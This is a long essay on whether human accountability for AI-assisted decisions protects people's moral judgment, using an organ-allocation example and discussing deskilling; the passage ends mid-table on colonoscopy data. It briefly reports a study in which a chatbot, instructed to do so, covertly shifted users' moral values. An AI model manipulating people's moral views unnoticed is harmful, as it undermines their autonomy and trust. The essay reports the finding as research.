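# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions as a safeguard against handing moral judgment to machines

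## Responsibility, accountability and two kinds of offloading

Moral offloading means passing a moral decision, or the blame for one, from a person to a machine. A person may let the machine do the moral deliberation and adopt its answer, or may treat the machine as responsible for a decision or its outcome. On most accounts a machine cannot bear responsibility. Some argue that this helps protect human judgment, because people stay answerable for what they decide with a machine's help and so have a lasting reason to keep thinking for themselves. Critics reply that human judgment will decline anyway, or that some moral decisions would be better left to machines.

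A hospital ethics committee might have one donated liver and two patients who need it. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) describes an AI system that helps such a committee by compiling the medical data, flagging inconsistencies in the records, calculating survival probabilities and finding precedents. The members keep the harder questions, such as how to weigh length of life against quality of life. Suppose the system also recommends a recipient. Ruth has the better predicted survival. Daniel is sicker, and he lives four hours from the clinic that would provide his follow-up care, which further lowers his predicted survival. The system recommends Ruth, the committee gives her the liver, and Daniel dies a month later. His family wants to know who is accountable.

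### Moral responsibility and its two conditions

In everyday speech, "responsibility" often means an obligation, as in "the committee has a responsibility to be fair." It can also mean being a cause. The technician who started the software that morning played some part in the outcome, but nobody would blame the technician for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes both of these from moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. Philosophers disagree about what blame is for. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that it serves to change future conduct, while P. F. Strawson, in 1962, tied it to the resentment people feel at ill will or indifference. Daniel's family might want either a better procedure next time or an admission from the committee that it treated him carelessly.

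Most philosophers attach two conditions to moral responsibility, both of which go back to Aristotle. One, the control condition, requires that the action be up to the agent. If a hospital director reverses a committee's vote, the result is not the committee's doing. Aristotle also distinguished voluntary action, which children and animals are capable of, from choice, which requires deliberation about means to an end.

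Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for a choice even if they could not have done otherwise. Many philosophers disagree, because they take "up to the agent" to mean that the agent could have done otherwise. Frankfurt's counterexample can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose the director wants Ruth to have the liver and will irresistibly change the members' minds if they start to waver. They never waver, so the director does nothing, and they argue the case through and pick Ruth for their own reasons. They could not have chosen Daniel, yet they seem responsible for choosing Ruth. Critics dispute whether such stories really remove every alternative. Still, if Frankfurt is right, a committee is not excused merely because something stood ready to overrule it.

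The epistemic condition requires that responsible agents know what they are doing and what matters about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things of which an agent plausibly has to be aware:

- the action itself (the members know that they are allocating a liver, not approving a draft list);
- its moral significance (passing over Daniel partly because of where he lives may be unfair);
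- its consequences (he will probably die);
- the alternatives (they could choose him).

Every item has its disputes. Suppose the members know that distance lowered Daniel's score, but it never strikes them as unfair. Some philosophers think awareness of the feature that makes the choice wrong is enough for blame. Others require a belief that the choice is wrong, and on their view these members have an excuse. (A minority treat the whole epistemic condition as part of the control condition, which makes little difference to the committee.)

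AI advice makes ignorance an especially common excuse. Perhaps nobody on the committee realised that the survival estimate took distance into account. Most philosophers accept ignorance as an excuse only if the agent is not at fault for it. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier lapse, whether an act or an omission, that leaves a person ignorant later. If the software came with a plain description of its inputs and the members never opened it, their blame for the choice derives from their blame for not reading the description. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the members are to blame for not reading it only if they knew at the time that this was wrong. Applied consistently, this requirement excuses a great many people whom we ordinarily blame. One reply is that the awareness need not be conscious at the moment of acting, since otherwise people could escape blame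 just by not thinking about what they were doing.

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina gives the example of a person who must decide whether to take home an unseen animal, knowing only that a classifier rates it as probably a dog. The classifier has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. She argues that relying on such a tool does not exempt anyone from responsibility, because an AI system does not coerce its user, who remains free to look for better information. She also separates responsibility for a decision from responsibility for an action, because a person who has decided but not yet acted can still change course. The ethics committee is in that position between its vote and the operation, when it could still ask where the survival estimate came from.

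Her argument is persuasive where the information could be found, but less so where nobody could have found it. Such cases motivate the idea of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one, human or machine, is a fitting target of blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, traced such gaps to machines that keep learning in use, so that neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this a culpability gap, one of four kinds of responsibility gap they distinguish, and note that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps without learning machines.

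### Accountability and liability

Daniel's family can demand an explanation without first settling any of this, because accountability is a social or legal relation. The standard analysis, from the study of public administration, is Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a superior, a professional body or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a damaged reputation, and they need only be possible. Publishing the committee's minutes would not be enough, because Bovens distinguishes transparency, which makes information available, from accountability, which requires a particular forum to scrutinise it.

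Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but people can anticipate being held to account. Committee members who expect to be questioned about a decision have a reason to think harder while making it, which is much of why people hope accountability will work as a safeguard.

It matters who gets to ask the questions. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) borrows Jeremy Waldron's distinction between answering to whoever delegated the task and answering for a wrong to the people it affected. The committee might report faithfully to the hospital board that appointed it and tell Daniel's family almost nothing. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect.

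Accountability can also exist without moral responsibility. A manager may have to account for a subordinate's mistake, and an owner for a dog's, without being to blame. Lechterman reports that some writers on AI go further and describe machines themselves as accountable though not responsible, arguing that people can sanction a machine by modifying or deleting it. This differs greatly from the relation Bovens describes, in which the actor must feel obliged to come forward. A program can generate an explanation on request, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a program to feel obliged to give one. When people call for accountability over AI-assisted decisions as a check on human conduct, they mean that a person or an organisation should be accountable.

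Legal liability is the narrower matter of exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as an order to pay damages. Under strict liability a party can be liable without being at fault, so a hospital might owe Daniel's family compensation even if every committee member reasoned impeccably. Conversely, the law may find nobody liable for a harm. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. Matthias observes that one can still ask who is morally responsible when nobody is legally liable. For much the same reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will settle the matter on their own. Such rules can determine who pays Daniel's family, but not whether anyone did wrong or whether anyone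 on the committee will think harder next time.

### Adviser, delegate and overseen decision-maker

The system in the example is an adviser. It makes a recommendation, and people decide. It could instead be a delegate that carries out a goal people have set. For example, the committee might instruct it to "get the most years of life out of this month's organs" and leave the matching to the software. It could also be the decision-maker, allocating each liver itself while a human overseer watches on a screen and can intervene.

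Most of the philosophical argument about accountability and judgment concerns the adviser, but much of the evidence comes from the other two roles. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who have a machine act for them. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. European law also addresses the overseer's role. The AI Act's provision on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand their limits and detect when they are going wrong.

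Results from one role may not apply to another, because the conditions of responsibility hold to different degrees. An ethics committee has time to deliberate, controls its choice and can ask for the evidence. A person who sets a goal may never learn how the machine met it. An overseer may have only seconds to act and few options. *Don't blame me* describes a dilemma for overseers: restricting what they can do may make the drone safer, but it weakens the link between their actions and any crash, and in the extreme case leaves them as scapegoats. If overseers in that position feel less responsible, they may be right, but it would not follow that committee members with a real choice feel the same.

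The roles also blur in practice. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, sorts workplace AI into assistants, arbiters and managers. An assistant supports a worker's decision. An arbiter, like the systems in finance, makes a decision that the worker then has to explain, so the worker is accountable in Bovens's sense without having judged anything. A manager directs the work, and the study counts some decision-support tools as managers because organisations expected staff to start from the system's recommendation. A hospital could turn its adviser into something like a manager, without changing the software, by asking for a written justification whenever the committee departs from the ranking.

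### Handing over judgment and shifting blame

That partner shows why the two kinds of offloading need separate names. Suppose the committee reads the AI's recommendation of Ruth and signs it within two minutes. When Daniel's family comes, the chair tells them that the committee itself chose Ruth and that any complaint should name its members. The committee has let the AI judge for it, but it has not shifted any of the blame.

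Now suppose that the members set the ranking aside, argue for two hours about distance, fairness and the quality of the years each patient might gain, and choose Ruth. The chair, who finds the meeting with Daniel's family unbearable, tells them that "the algorithm put Daniel second". The statement is true, but the algorithm did not decide the case. The chair has shifted blame to it even though the committee did all the judging itself.

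People can use a machine's help without handing over their judgment. Yang, following the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, distinguishes deferring, or giving up one's own judgment for another's, from heeding, or weighing another's view while still judging for oneself. A committee that takes a survival probability from the software has not deferred on a moral question. Adopting a single ranking is more problematic. The system needs some weighting of longer life against urgent need to rank Ruth above Daniel, and members who adopt the ranking also adopt that weighting, whether or not they know what it is.

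Handing over moral judgment puts at risk practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the practised ability to judge well what to do in particular situations. A committee member who has it sees that Daniel's distance from the clinic raises a question of fairness as well as one of prognosis. People acquire this ability by using it, so a committee that gets out of the habit of judging may become worse at it.

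People can also hand over judgment without deciding to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. For example, members might miss an error in Daniel's file because the software did not flag it, or back the recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of them. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions cannot prevent it.

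So a committee may accept all the blame for a decision without having done any of the thinking. The argument that machines cannot take the blame is, on its face, only about shifting blame. Applying it to the committee that signs in two minutes requires also showing that being unable to shift responsibility onto a machine stops people from handing it their judgment.

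## The case that accountability keeps people judging

In *Against Moral Deference*, published in April 2026 in *Dianoia*, an undergraduate philosophy journal at Boston College, Yang argues that accountability keeps people exercising moral judgment. The paper concerns artificial moral agents, still hypothetical systems that would set their own ethical standards and act on them without a person directing them in real time. Some Aristotelian philosophers fear that people would leave moral decisions to such machines and lose their practical wisdom. Yang expects much less of this, because people will still have to answer for the decisions. If a machine that sophisticated cannot take responsibility, the ethics committee's ranking software certainly cannot, so the argument should cover both.

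### The argument in four steps

Yang does not number the premises, but they amount to this:

1. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility, however capable it is.
2. Responsibility for a decision made with a machine's help therefore stays with the people who use it.
3. People who will answer for a decision have a strong incentive to engage with the machine's advice instead of simply adopting it.
4. Engaging with the advice exercises practical wisdom, which preserves it and can also train it.

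So the defect that rules machines out as moral agents ends up protecting human judgment.

Yang supports the first premise by arguing that seeing what matters morally takes feelings such as pity and shame, which a machine without consciousness would lack. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper in medical ethics, likewise concludes that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool incapable of ethical judgment.

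If the machine is not to blame for a harm, perhaps nobody is, as in Matthias's responsibility gaps. People are responsible only if they meet the control and epistemic conditions themselves. The ethics committee probably does, but someone with two seconds to stop a drone may not. The argument therefore works best where the machine is an adviser, which is also the role Yang recommends.

### Heeding and deferring

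Yang's idea of engaging with advice comes from the "principle of epistemic heed," which Tsai and Ku proposed in 2024. They imagine a superintelligence that is technically perfect and poses no danger. Aristotelians would still want people to reason for themselves as much as possible, because they regard the exercise of reason as part of living well. A critic would tell people to adopt the superintelligence's opinions, since those are more likely to be true. Tsai and Ku try to satisfy both by proposing that people should exercise their own reason as much as they can and pay careful attention to the machine's opinion whenever they can get it.

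Tsai and Ku also suggest a rough procedure, though they say that heeding is more like a skill than a fixed routine. In the liver case, the members would first argue the case through and reach a provisional view, for example that Daniel should have it. They would then look at the software's recommendation and try to understand the reasoning and data behind it. Next they would compare it with their own view. Where the two differed, they would take seriously the possibility that the machine is better placed, because it can process more data, handles probabilities better and lacks some human biases. Finally they would decide, giving weight to both views and leaning towards the machine's where it is clearly superior.

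People who defer, by contrast, would have believed the opposite if the machine had given the opposite answer. One could ask the committee members who chose Ruth whether they would have chosen Daniel if the software had put him first. Members who deferred would have to say yes, while members who heeded the software would say it depends on whether its reasons for putting him first were good.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws almost the same line for questions of fact, between letting an AI system's output replace a user's reasons and counting it as one reason among others. Lange prefers the second, partly because it keeps experts in practice. They have to watch for cases outside the system's tested domain, signs of bias, disagreement from a comparable authority, and evidence the system may have missed. But if they find none of these, Lange says they should defer. Tsai and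 Ku also lean towards the machine when it is clearly superior. A committee that heeds the machine and one that defers to it could therefore vote the same way in case after case, and no one could tell from the votes which committee was which.

Tsai and Ku address why anyone should bother heeding if the machine is right anyway. They answer that people still walk and run for exercise, although vehicles are faster. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks only efficiency matters, but it is less reassuring about what people will do, since many people know that walking is good for them and still take the car.

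Tsai and Ku say how people ought to treat advice. Yang adds that people have a motive to treat it that way because they will have to answer for the result. Yang puts more emphasis on another claim, that working with a machine can improve people's judgment.

### Two ways advice could improve judgment

One way is to let the software do the routine groundwork, so that the members can put their attention into the harder moral questions. Calculators offer some precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The early evidence on AI is less encouraging. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports a meta-analysis in which AI produced large learning gains overall, but the gains shrank or reversed for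 higher-order skills, the ones Yang hopes to free attention for.

It is also unclear how much attention a committee would gain. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI help always reduced effort but did not always save time, even though tasks felt shorter. The members might finish the paperwork less tired but with no extra time to argue about Daniel, and they might use any time they did save to go home early.

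The routine work also involves more moral judgment than Yang's example suggests. Software that searches for precedents by matching patients' age and diagnosis will find different cases if it also matches their distance from a clinic. Choosing which criteria to use means deciding which features of Daniel's case matter, and the members would want to make that decision themselves.

The case is more promising when people disagree with the software. Suppose the committee leans towards Daniel and the software recommends Ruth. Yang thinks the members must look closely at the software's reasoning, because they will have to answer for the choice. If they do, they may find that the software is right and correct their own reasoning, or they may find a flaw and so exercise the critical judgment that practical wisdom requires.

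Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, help explain how this could work. They compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window, which lets her see for herself instead of relying on the speaker. Moral advice can likewise help someone see why an act is wrong, which prepares her better for new cases than just accepting a verdict. Even mistaken advice can help in this way. A member who wonders what lowered Daniel's ranking might discover the role of distance and see an unfairness that the software did not account for. But the user has to think the output through, and Landes and colleagues warn that blindly following moral advice is easy because it spares people the effort of deliberating.

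People may also learn less than hoped from disagreeing with a machine. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, and that even a failed check teaches them something if a correct explanation follows. So far the theory is backed by simulations, but Trattner also describes three relevant experiments by Gajos and Mamykina on judging the nutrients in meals. People who gave their own answer and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Yet Tsai and Ku recommend this same approach of deciding first and then studying the machine's answer. People did learn from the AI's explanations when no recommendation came with them, so a committee might learn more from software that set out the considerations without showing its ranking.

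The nutrition experiments had a correct answer to learn from, but the committee's decision does not. Daniel's death does not show that he should have received the liver, because Ruth might have died without it. The members can still learn by finding a bad inference or a consideration they overlooked, but they may never know which side of the disagreement was right.

They might also change their minds without learning anything. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. They did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An honest adviser would have no such instructions, but the result shows that talking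 with a machine that disagrees can change someone's moral views without improving their judgment. In a dissertation, Wolff describes people who received conflicting advice from an AI and a human. They relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and Wolff concludes that they used both advisers mainly as a shortcut.

Yang is right that advice can train judgment, but an adviser that sometimes disagrees is not enough. People need to form their own view, look into the reasons for the machine's advice, and have some way to find out where they went wrong.

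### The reliability sum

Yang gives a further reason for keeping people in charge, which is meant to hold even if we set responsibility aside. Ethical decisions usually involve several steps, which include assessing the situation, identifying what is relevant, weighing the alternatives, and adjusting as things change. If a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets five in a row right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.95¹⁰, or just under 60%. Yang concludes that we could trust a machine over a long chain of decisions only if its accuracy at each step approached 99.99%, which may never be achievable.

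The multiplication is correct, and it is worth seeing how quickly the figures change:

| Accuracy per step | All 5 steps right | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

For a ten-step decision, 99.5% accuracy per step would give about a 95% chance of getting everything right. The 99.99% figure therefore reflects how little error Yang would tolerate from something that cannot answer for its mistakes, not the result of the calculation, so responsibility has not really been set aside.

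Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but only as an illustration. They state that it assumes accuracy is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the whole task.

Errors often come in clusters, and this matters more than it might seem. Imagine a hundred decisions of ten steps each, with 50 errors among the thousand steps. That is 95% accuracy. If the errors fall independently, about 40 of the hundred decisions will contain at least one. If they bunch together, five to a decision, they spoil only ten decisions and leave 90 intact. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found clustering of a milder sort in the step-by-step reasoning of AI models, where the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistaken one. (If Yang's 95% means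 the accuracy of each step *given that everything before it was right*, the sum holds however the errors are related. But Yang describes it as the accuracy of any single judgment, which sounds like an average.)

Mistakes can also be corrected. One of Yang's own layers, "adjusting as things change", is a chance to notice that an earlier step went wrong, but it would be unwise to count on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study looked only at failures, it doesn't show how often agents recover. Some errors also don't change the result, as when the software misjudges how much distance matters but still ranks the two patients in the right order.

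Machines can also complete some long chains of steps. In a test by Sinha and colleagues that involved looking up numbers and keeping a running total, OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. Adding numbers is very different from weighing urgency against length of life, and nobody can check a moral judgment against an answer sheet in the same way. Still, the result is some reason to be cautious about calling very high accuracy impossible in principle.

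The same calculation applies equally to people, which is a more serious problem. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that people almost never switched on easy cases but did so about 10–18% of the time on controversial ones. If each case has a right answer, someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time can be right at most 85% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting five steps in a row right is 44%, and for ten steps it is 20%.

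These were members of the public answering online, often within seconds, and an ethics committee that argues for two hours should do better. A changed answer can also be the result of deliberation rather than a lapse. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count while they were explaining their reasons. Still, nothing here suggests that a committee comes close to 99.99%, and if that is the standard for being trusted with a long chain of moral decisions, people fail it too.

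The calculation does support having someone check the work. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors at each step and introduces none. Accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from 60% to 78%. This is a decent argument for human involvement, but the reviewer has to judge at every step, because the chance stays at 60% if a committee approves the ranking in two minutes.

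### From responsibility to judgment

The argument depends on the step to its third premise, from "people cannot shift responsibility onto a machine" to "people will not hand it their judgment". Yang takes this step quickly, writing that because machines cannot bear responsibility, "humans cannot offload moral judgment onto them". But the committee that signed in two minutes shows that people can offload their judgment while remaining responsible, whatever they say about the algorithm.

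A taxpayer who hires an accountant to prepare a return still signs it and stays liable for what it says, which is a good reason to read it. Many people sign without reading. They know they are liable, but they think the accountant is probably right, and they have other things to do.

Yang describes the strength of this incentive in different ways. In the abstract, Yang writes of a "decisive incentive" to retain final moral authority, in the body of the paper of "strong incentives" to stay active, and in the conclusion of people being compelled to engage. An incentive does not compel people if something else outweighs it. Yang also says that people stand to benefit from working with a machine "so long as we heed rather than defer", but the incentive was supposed to settle whether they will.

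One version of the argument avoids the difficulty. It holds that people who remain responsible have good reason to keep judging, and that a committee that does not bother deserves blame. That seems right, and it would be right even if every committee in the country signed within two minutes. But in that case accountability would not be preserving anyone's practical wisdom. Accountability works as a safeguard only if it changes what people do. Yang predicts that it will, and expects the scale of deference to be limited. This prediction is about behaviour, so analysing the concept of responsibility cannot establish it.

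People seem reluctant to give up the final say. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants chose among three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted on a new task, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Asked whose advice they wanted, they most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, so they were not simply looking for agreement. These results mildly support Yang's argument, but the tasks were hypothetical, the study did not test whether accountability explained this reluctance, and people can keep the final say without exercising judgment, as the two-minute committee did.

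For the prediction to hold for the committee, several things would have to be true:

- The members believe that the moral decision is theirs. Some professionals plainly do think this way. One of the trainee doctors interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that ethics "stays completely with us".
- They care about deserving blame, or they expect somebody to ask questions. Moral responsibility by itself puts no pressure on a person who does neither, which is why the argument needs accountability as well.
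- "The software recommended it" does not work as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when someone followed advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The difference was only two or three points on the study's scale.
- Thinking for themselves protects them better than following the ranking does. It might not. If the members overrule the software and the patient dies, they have to explain why they thought they knew better. Fear of that conversation could make an accountable committee more inclined to defer.
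- They have the time, information and competence to examine the advice.
- The prospect of answering for a bad decision outweighs the effort of thinking, including late on a Friday, with a case that looks routine and software that has usually been right.
- They do their thinking before they decide. A committee can also prepare for questions by adopting the ranking and then composing a good justification for it, which takes some skill but leaves the moral question to the machine.

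## The case that judgment erodes anyway

The accountability argument depends on motive, since people who will have to answer for a decision should want to think it through. Critics can accept this and still expect human judgment to decline, because people can want to judge well without being able to.

### Losing the occasions to judge

Yang was replying to two philosophers, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who argued in 2022 that AI will wear away practical wisdom even if it works well. They accept that engineers can correct biased systems and that algorithms may come to hire and sentence people more fairly than humans do, but they worry about the people who used to make those decisions.

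Eisikovits and Feldman argue that much of the practice that builds practical wisdom comes from routine decisions, many of them made at work, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. AI is taking over such decisions, so people get less practice and their judgment weakens, however good the machine's decisions are. As Aristotelians, Eisikovits and Feldman would count this as a serious loss even if outcomes improved.

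One of their examples is a phone call asking for money for the orphans of police officers. To respond well, a person has to work out quickly whether the request is trustworthy, what she can afford this month, how much she has already given and how this cause compares with others. If she keeps making such judgments as a generous person would, she eventually becomes generous. Software might distribute her money better, but using it wouldn't make her generous.

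This argument doesn't depend on the machine being wrong or on anyone escaping blame, which makes it awkward for Yang. Eisikovits and Feldman also retell the story of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who gave an armed robber less than the minimum sentence. He had lost his job and used a toy gun in a panic about feeding his family, and she let him work by day and return to jail at night. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, Forer imposed it and then resigned. Sentencing rules are not AI, but they replaced her judgment in a similar way, even though she still had to pass the sentence.

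The story doesn't fully support Eisikovits and Feldman's argument. Forer lost an occasion to use her judgment, but nothing suggests that she lost the ability, and resigning was itself a considered moral decision. To conclude that losing such occasions erodes the ability, they have to show that people won't get the practice elsewhere. Some people may move up to more strategic decisions, but Eisikovits and Feldman doubt that there will be enough of those jobs. Others might develop their judgment through family life and hobbies, but Eisikovits and Feldman reply that this depends on governments making a life with less work secure, and on people not becoming passive once they have it.

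They also suggest that making fewer judgments at work could weaken people's judgment at home. That is possible, but they offer no evidence for it, and a loan officer whose bank has automated her decisions still has to decide whether to lend money to her brother. In 2022 this was a good reason to doubt that the damage would spread, but it is a weaker reason now that she can ask a chatbot whether to lend him the money.

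### Wanting to judge well and being able to

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss "moral deskilling", by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories brought in automated tools. She applied the idea to soldiers and automated weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), and extended it to new media and social robots in a 2015 paper.

Perhaps the most direct objection to the accountability argument comes from Vallor's account of how skill relates to virtue. An honest person has to know when to tell the truth, to whom, and how much of it, and she learns this by practice. This skill isn't enough for virtue, because a person can have it and fail to use it, but someone who lacks it will fail even if she sincerely wants to do well.

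Accountability can give the ethics committee's members a reason to want to treat Daniel fairly, but it doesn't teach them to notice that his four-hour journey to the clinic raises a question of fairness. If they have lost the habit of noticing such things, they could examine the ranking conscientiously, find nothing wrong and approve it.

Vallor expects the risk to remain even where a human stays "on the loop", supervising a weapon that acts by itself. But she treats deskilling as an empirical question that must be settled separately for each technology and setting, and she acknowledges that computers have so far moved many workers on to more demanding tasks. She therefore describes how judgment could erode under accountability, but does not show that it will.

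Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, compares moral skill with flying. He writes that airlines could automate a whole flight, but pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts and handle takeoff and landing themselves, so that they can still do the difficult parts if the autopilot fails. Yang divides the work between software and committee similarly.

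This arrangement suits pilots partly because every flight has a landing, which gives them regular practice. A committee that sees a contested case only twice a year gets far less, and its members may need the easier cases to keep their skills. Green also fears that once few people have a skill, few will be able to tell when the machine is making mistakes. An accountable committee would then have good reason to catch the software's errors but wouldn't know how to recognize them.

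### Environments that discourage judgment

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, objects to treating the decline as a personal failing. Ferdman is concerned with basic capacities, including those for reasoning, moral and social life, creativity and willpower, rather than particular skills such as basket-weaving, whose loss may do no harm. Ferdman argues that people develop these capacities only where their surroundings invite them to. A "capacity-hostile environment" offers few such invitations and discourages people from looking for them elsewhere.

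Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. It proposes a plan for the day, or for resolving a quarrel with a friend, and the user refines the plan and follows it. Over time the user may become "a plan-follower rather than a plan-former". Ferdman welcomes some automation, such as the washing machine, and sees no harm in using an assistant as a calendar, or in handing over some planning if people use their capacities in other activities instead. The trouble comes when one assistant takes over so many small decisions, in so many parts of life, that the user gets little practice.

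Ferdman thinks willpower is one of the capacities people need to exercise, and tools that spare them effort give them less practice at it. Asking people to make an effort to keep judging for themselves therefore relies on a capacity they now exercise less. Ferdman borrows the phrase "virtuous superheroes" for people who could resist these effects by will alone.

People also learn from one another how to do something well and why it is worth doing well. Imagine someone who joins the ethics committee after it has used the ranking software for five years. If her colleagues usually open the ranking, find it reasonable and move on, she will learn to do the same. She may take her responsibility seriously and still not miss the two-hour arguments, because she has never seen one.

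If Ferdman is right, merely keeping people responsible is a weak protection, because each person must resist their surroundings alone. But accountability can also be part of those surroundings. A hospital that required members to argue a case aloud before anyone saw the ranking would encourage them to use their own judgment. Ferdman's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Yang's confidence in individual incentives than to accountability itself.

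Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, describes a related danger, "moral complacency", in which AI lulls people into giving up responsibility for the decisions they make with it. The term covers giving up judgment as well as responsibility. Kaas attributes it to three problems that occur together: the machines are opaque, people trust them too much, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what the machines do.

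The combination matters because solving one problem might otherwise ease another. Members who distrusted an opaque system could look for evidence elsewhere, and members who expected to be blamed might be slower to trust it. Even if Yang is right about where responsibility lies, people act on where they believe it lies. If the committee thinks the hospital vetted the software, and the hospital thinks the committee is checking it, both are still responsible but neither feels much pressure to examine it.

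### The easy chair

One of the three objections Yang considers comes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote about "focal practices" such as running, gardening and cooking a meal. These take effort and skill, and the effort is part of what makes them good. Borgmann worried that technology, by sparing people the effort, would also deprive them of that good. Someone who comes home tired may know that a walk would refresh her and still sit down with a beer and watch television. Similarly, people might value moral reflection and still accept the machine's recommendation because it is convenient.

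Yang agrees that this would be a problem but thinks it "may not be detrimental". Unlike an evening in the chair, moral decisions often have high stakes, and for these Yang relies on the incentive that comes with responsibility.

This reply is reasonable for a few grave and public decisions. People do take more care over a liver than over an evening's entertainment, and an ethics committee has a scheduled meeting and colleagues who may object. But in the liver case, Ruth and Daniel have most of what is at stake. A passive committee member risks being criticized later, and the chance of that may be small if the software is usually right.

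Borgmann's tired person also knows she has a reason to go for a walk, but she stays in the chair.

The reply also leaves out most of moral life. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that people build judgment through small decisions, such as how much to give to a caller. The incentive Yang relies on hardly applies to these decisions, because the stakes are low and nobody will ask for an explanation. People could stay alert for grave decisions and still gradually lose the practice that prepares them for those decisions.

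### Routine tasks as training

The habit objection applies to the tasks that Yang wants to automate. If practical wisdom depends on continuous practice, compiling a patient's records and searching for precedents may be part of how committee members learn to see what matters. Ferdman cites Lisanne Bainbridge's well-known 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, for the point that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Automating routine work therefore takes away the practice people need to handle the exceptions left to them.

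Yang accepts that foundational tasks have some training value. Yang argues that children should not become overly reliant on moral machines, and that education and regulation can prevent this, though supervision may be difficult. Adults, in Yang's view, have already developed their capacities, and "we can trust that they will remain fairly engaged" because they bear the responsibility. If they feel their lower-order skills need sharpening, they can always do the work themselves.

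A mature capacity probably survives a good deal of disuse, and people do take up old practices again. But many learners are adults. A junior doctor or a new committee member has a developed character but very little experience of allocating organs, so Yang's answer for children would suit them better than the one for adults. Yang also expects people to notice when their skills need work, but Ferdman argues that people learn to value mastery by approaching it, so someone with only a shallow version of a skill may not see what is missing.

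The best-known evidence that experienced adults can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

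| | Before AI was introduced | After AI was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
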